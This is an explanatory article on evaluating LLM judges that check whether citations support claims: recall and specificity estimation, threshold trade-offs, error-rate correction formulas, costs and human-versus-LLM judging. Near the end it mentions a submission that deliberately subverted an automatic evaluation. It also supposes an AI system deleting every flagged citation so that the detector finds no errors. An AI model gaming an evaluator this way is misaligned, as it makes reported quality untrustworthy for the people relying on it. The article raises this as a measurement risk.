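Two people should label each sampled citation independently, without seeing the detector's result, and then resolve their disagreements. With only one reader, that reader's mistakes would count as the detector's, and readers who see the detector's result may accept it without checking. Their original labels are worth keeping, since kappa can't be calculated from the reconciled ones.

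The sample must include citations that the detector passed. Checking only the flags gives precision, but it reveals nothing about the errors the detector missed. Suppose the two readers label 200 flagged citations and 200 passed ones, both chosen at random, and find 69 errors in the first group and 22 in the second. The editor scales each group up to its full size:

Errors caught: 69 / 200 × 2,527 ≈ 872

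Errors missed: 22 / 200 × 7,473 ≈ 822

Recall: 872 / (872 + 822) ≈ 0.51

Skipping the scaling would give a recall of 69 / 91, or 0.76, because the sample contains a much larger share of the flags than of the passes. Even the correct estimate is imprecise because the sample has only 22 errors among the passed citations, and the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 0.42 to 0.61.

Recall for each error type is harder to measure. If the 91 errors in the sample fell evenly into nine types, there would be about ten of each, and a detector that caught five of the ten could have a true recall for that type anywhere from 0.24 to 0.76. The editor can add known examples of the types detectors tend to miss, such as overgeneralisation and partial support. Those results belong in a separate table, especially if someone planted the errors, because the added examples don't reflect how often each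 type occurs.

### Choosing a threshold and referring cases to people

A lower threshold for flagging catches more errors but raises more false alarms, so the best setting depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. A false alarm wastes the time it takes to open a source. A missed error may do almost no harm in a background sentence but a great deal in a treatment guideline.

The table compares three invented settings of the detector. The middle setting is the one used so far. The last three columns give a weighted total of errors, counting each false alarm as 1 and each miss as 2, 4 or 10.

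| Setting | Recall | Specificity | Misses | False alarms | Miss = 2 | Miss = 4 | Miss = 10 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Few flags | 0.30 | 0.95 | 1,190 | 415 | **2,795** | 5,175 | 12,315 |
| Middle | 0.51 | 0.80 | 833 | 1,660 | 3,326 | **4,992** | 9,990 |
| Many flags | 0.70 | 0.60 | 510 | 3,320 | 4,340 | 5,360 | **8,420** |

Each setting is best for one of the three assumptions about how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. The middle setting is best when a miss is between about 3.5 and 5 times as bad. The editor could also vary the setting by citation, flagging more of those that support a paper's main conclusions.

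A person should review borderline cases, including scores close to the threshold, verdicts of partial support and claims whose evidence may be in a table the detector hasn't read. This can create a lot of work. In the test by Mocan and colleagues, the tool chose "partially supported" for 25 of the 118 claims that the annotator considered fully supported. The hand-labelled sample will show whether the detector's mistakes cluster near the threshold. If they don't, reviewing the scores near the threshold is no better than reviewing a random selection.

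Reviewers seem more willing to question a "not supported" verdict than a "supported" one. Eleven experienced reviewers tried the tool, and most strongly agreed that they would re-check "not supported" verdicts. They were also wary of accepting "supported" verdicts without review, but someone with 7,473 citations marked "supported" can't re-check them all.

### Correcting the flag rate

The editor may also want to report how many of the journal's citations are wrong. The flag rate of 25.3% is not the answer, because it includes false alarms and leaves out missed errors. If *π* is the true error rate, *r* the recall and *s* the specificity, the flag rate *f* is:

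f = rπ + (1 − s)(1 − π)

The first term is the wrong citations that the detector catches, and the second is the correct ones that it flags by mistake. Collecting the terms in *π* gives:

f = (r + s − 1)π + (1 − s)

Solving for *π* gives the correction:

π = (f + s − 1) / (r + s − 1)

In the example, this recovers the true rate:

π = (0.2527 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.51 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.0527 / 0.31 = 0.17

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend it for LLM judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same derivation. Lee and colleagues also show that the direction of the bias depends on the true rate. With the recall and specificity in the example, the flag rate is too high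 when fewer than 29% of citations are wrong and too low when more than 29% are.

The denominator, 0.31, is Youden's *J*, a measure of the detector's quality. Dividing by it multiplies every error in the flag rate by more than three. Suppose the editor believes specificity is 0.80 when it is really 0.75. The detector would then flag 29.4% of the citations, and the formula would convert this to an error rate of 30%.

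For a detector this weak, it is better to estimate the error rate by hand. If two readers labelled 400 randomly chosen citations, their estimate would have a 95% margin of error of about 3.7 percentage points. If the editor instead used those labels to estimate the detector's recall and specificity, and then corrected its flag rate, Lee and colleagues' variance formula implies a margin of about 13.5 points. By their criterion, recall and specificity would both have to be about 0.90 for the corrected estimate to be more precise at this error rate. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and none was accurate enough to improve on human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough to do so on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

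A method called PPI++ uses the hand-labelled error rate as its starting point and adjusts it slightly:

estimate = error rate in the sample + λ × (flag rate overall − flag rate in the sample)

The best value of *λ* depends on how well the flags predict real errors, and is about 0.23 in the example. If the share of flagged citations happened to be two percentage points lower in the sample than in the full set, the estimate would rise by about half a percentage point. The gain in precision is small, equivalent to labelling about 7% more citations, but a poor detector can't make the estimate much worse either.

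### When recall differs between systems or error types

The correction assumes that recall and specificity are the same in the new material as in the labelled sample. This is a risky assumption because detectors catch some types of error more easily than others. Suppose the detector's recall is 0.72 for major errors and 0.30 for minor ones. That makes 0.51 overall in a sample with equal numbers of each. The editor then uses 0.51 to compare two journals with different mixes of errors:

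| | Journal A | Journal B |
|---|---:|---:|
| True error rate | 14% | 20% |
| Share of errors that are major | 80% | 20% |
| Actual recall | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| Flag rate | 26.1% | 23.7% |
| Corrected error rate, assuming a recall of 0.51 | 20% | 12% |

Journal B has more errors than the other journal, but its flag rate was about 2 percentage points lower. The correction widened that gap to 8 points, which made the comparison more misleading.

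Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real reversal of this kind when LLM judges marked answers to biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. Google's Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, but in the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, Gemma scored 12.7 points lower than Qwen. Correcting both scores with the same sensitivity and specificity widened that gap to 33 points (confidence interval 19 to 49). The judge was much worse at marking Gemma's answers, with a *J* of 0.09, compared with 0.38 for Qwen's.

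Correcting each model separately removed the false certainty, but left an interval from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but its estimate of a 15-point lead was too large. Fiedler recommends measuring *J* separately for each model before comparing them, and making a weaker claim if the values are low or far apart.

Godbole and Jia tested the correction on groundedness. They compared the 7B MiniCheck model's estimates with human labels for the output of six language models in RAGTruth. They used one language model's output to measure MiniCheck's error rates, then estimated the share of unsupported claims for the other five. The table shows how far the estimates were off on average, in percentage points.

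| Type of text | No correction | Correction formula | Threshold matched to human error rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles | 3.9 | 15.3 | 1.9 |
| Summaries of recent news | 3.0 | 10.5 | 2.3 |
| Answers to search questions | 14.4 | 7.2 | 3.4 |
| Descriptions of businesses | 15.4 | 26.9 | 6.0 |

The formula made the estimates worse for three of the four types of text. It did especially badly when the researchers calibrated it on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model with the fewest errors. The estimates for CNN and Daily Mail summaries were then off by an average of 65.6 points, because there were too few unsupported claims to measure the detector's performance on them. Godbole and Jia therefore advise against calibrating on the most accurate system.

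Choosing a threshold at which the detector's error rate matched the human one worked much better, but maximizing balanced accuracy made the error-rate estimates worse for every type of text. A threshold that sorts individual claims well may therefore give a poor estimate of the error rate.

Comparing detectors by balanced accuracy doesn't avoid the problem. On a set of interview summaries, GPT-4 Turbo and a small MiniCheck model had the same balanced accuracy, but GPT-4 Turbo underestimated the room for improvement by 12.3 points and the MiniCheck model overestimated it by 11.2. For whole summaries instead of single claims, the errors grew to 18.3 and 21.2 points. The detectors were somewhat more reliable at ranking systems. GPT-4 Turbo misjudged whether two systems differed significantly in 26% of pairs, but no detector reversed the order of two systems when the human labels showed a clear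 difference.

### The 34% error rate in biomedical citations

Sarol and colleagues used the three-step method with Gemini 1.5 Pro to check 2,898 citations of the 100 most cited open-access articles in PubMed Central. The model judged 981 (34%) to be wrong. They see this as confirmation that citation errors are common in the medical literature. But 34% is the share of citations the model flagged, and the actual error rate could be much lower or higher.

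With the method's recall of 0.51, the corrected error rate depends heavily on its specificity, which the researchers don't report:

| Assumed specificity | Corrected error rate |
|---:|---:|
| 0.70 | 18% |
| 0.75 | 34% |
| 0.80 | 44% |
| 0.85 | 52% |
| 0.90 | 58% |

If the test set had about 600 citations, the method's accuracy on it suggests a specificity of about 0.79. The corrected rate would then be 42%, close to the 39.2% that annotators found by hand in the Sarol corpus. This suggests that 34% isn't wildly wrong for citations of this kind. However, the 39.2% is hard to compare with the 16.9% in the medical audits because it also includes citations with an unclear target.

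Two other results from the same study are even harder to interpret. The researchers report that 98 of the 100 cited articles were cited incorrectly at least once. But each article had about 29 citations in the sample, so a detector that wrongly flagged 20% of correct citations would be expected to flag at least one for nearly every article, even if there were no errors. The researchers also found errors in 37% of the 2,000 citing articles, but the same false alarm rate could produce flags in about a quarter of them.

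### Running costs

The method of He and colleagues costs about one US cent per citation, so it could check all 10,000 citations in the example for little more than $100. The researchers assume that a model rereads the cited article for every citation, so a journal whose authors often cite the same articles might pay less by reusing the results.

Following up the flags costs far more than running the detector. If a person needs 15 minutes per flag, checking all 2,527 flags would take about 630 hours and find 867 real errors, or roughly 44 minutes per error. Checking the same number of citations at random would find only about 430 errors. A detector that raised fewer false alarms could therefore save money even at several times the price.

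He et al. recommend using their system for screening and having experts review the claims it labels as major errors. They suggest that publishers save money by checking only the most important citations, such as those that support central conclusions, numerical findings or choices of method. In the example, reviewing only the major errors would save time but leave most minor errors in print.

A check is also fairly quick. The tool by Mocan and colleagues took a median of 11 minutes per manuscript, mostly to find and download the cited papers. The researchers see copyright and privacy as larger obstacles, since copyright restricts what a tool may do with full texts, and unpublished manuscripts may lose their privacy when sent to an outside AI company.

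### Replacing human judges with language models

Much of the debate over replacing human judges comes from research on search engines, where assessors decide whether a document is relevant to a query. Support is a narrower question than relevance, but many of the same arguments apply.

LLM judges are practical because people can check only a small share of the citations. At TREC 2024, the budget allowed human assessors to check only the first citation in each sentence, and at most two submissions per group for each task, whereas a model could have checked everything. People also overlook evidence when they read too quickly. Thakur and colleagues concluded that LLM judges could be a reliable alternative to human assessors, partly because GPT-4o ranked systems in much the same order as the assessors did.

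*Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024) argues that any set of judgments limits the performance it can measure. A system gets a perfect score by always agreeing with the judge, so a better system loses points when it correctly disagrees. The paper accepts that this also applies to human judges, but developers already build the strongest language models into the systems they are testing, and a test based on a model's judgments can't show that a system has outperformed that model. This is a good argument against using one model as the only standard, but it is weaker when the judge has an advantage over the system, such as the full text of a source from which the system saw only a passage.

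Developers can also build their systems around the judge. *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024) describes a submission that showed how to deliberately subvert an automatic evaluation. It predicts that even honest developers will weaken the match between human and automatic scores as they add LLM judgments to their own systems. The same could happen with citations. If an AI system deleted every citation flagged by the detector in the example, the detector would then find no errors, although 11% of the remaining citations would be wrong. The correction formula would give an error rate of −65%, because the detector would have zero recall on the remaining errors.

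The TREC support scores show no clear sign of this decline yet, since human and automatic rankings still matched well in 2025. But the risk will grow if developers use the same judges to train or filter their systems.

*Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) argues that LLM judges reduce human work without replacing it. Their verdicts are noisy, but they can help developers choose which versions of a system people should evaluate. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. It also found that models and people often disagreed when marking the useful parts of a relevant document, a task close to finding an evidence passage.

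The evidence on citations best supports the middle position. An LLM judge is good enough to compare versions of a system during development if people occasionally check the comparison. Human labels are still necessary for a published error rate, because the judge's mistakes can be larger than the difference someone wants to report. A person should also read the source before anyone tells an author that a citation is wrong, since about two thirds of the flags in the example are false alarms.

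### What a published groundedness score should state

Fiedler offers a checklist for reporting the results of LLM judges in general. For groundedness, a published score should state:

- what counted as one claim, and which citations or sentences were left out;
- the definition of each label, and whether partial support counts as a pass;
- the detector's version, prompt and threshold, and how much of each source it read;
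- how many sources it could not obtain;
- how many items people labelled, how they chose them, whether they saw the detector's verdicts and how well they agreed;
- recall and specificity with confidence intervals, and recall for each type of error;
- whether the error rate is a raw flag rate, a corrected one or an estimate from human labels, with its confidence interval;
- for comparisons, the detector's recall and specificity on each system separately.
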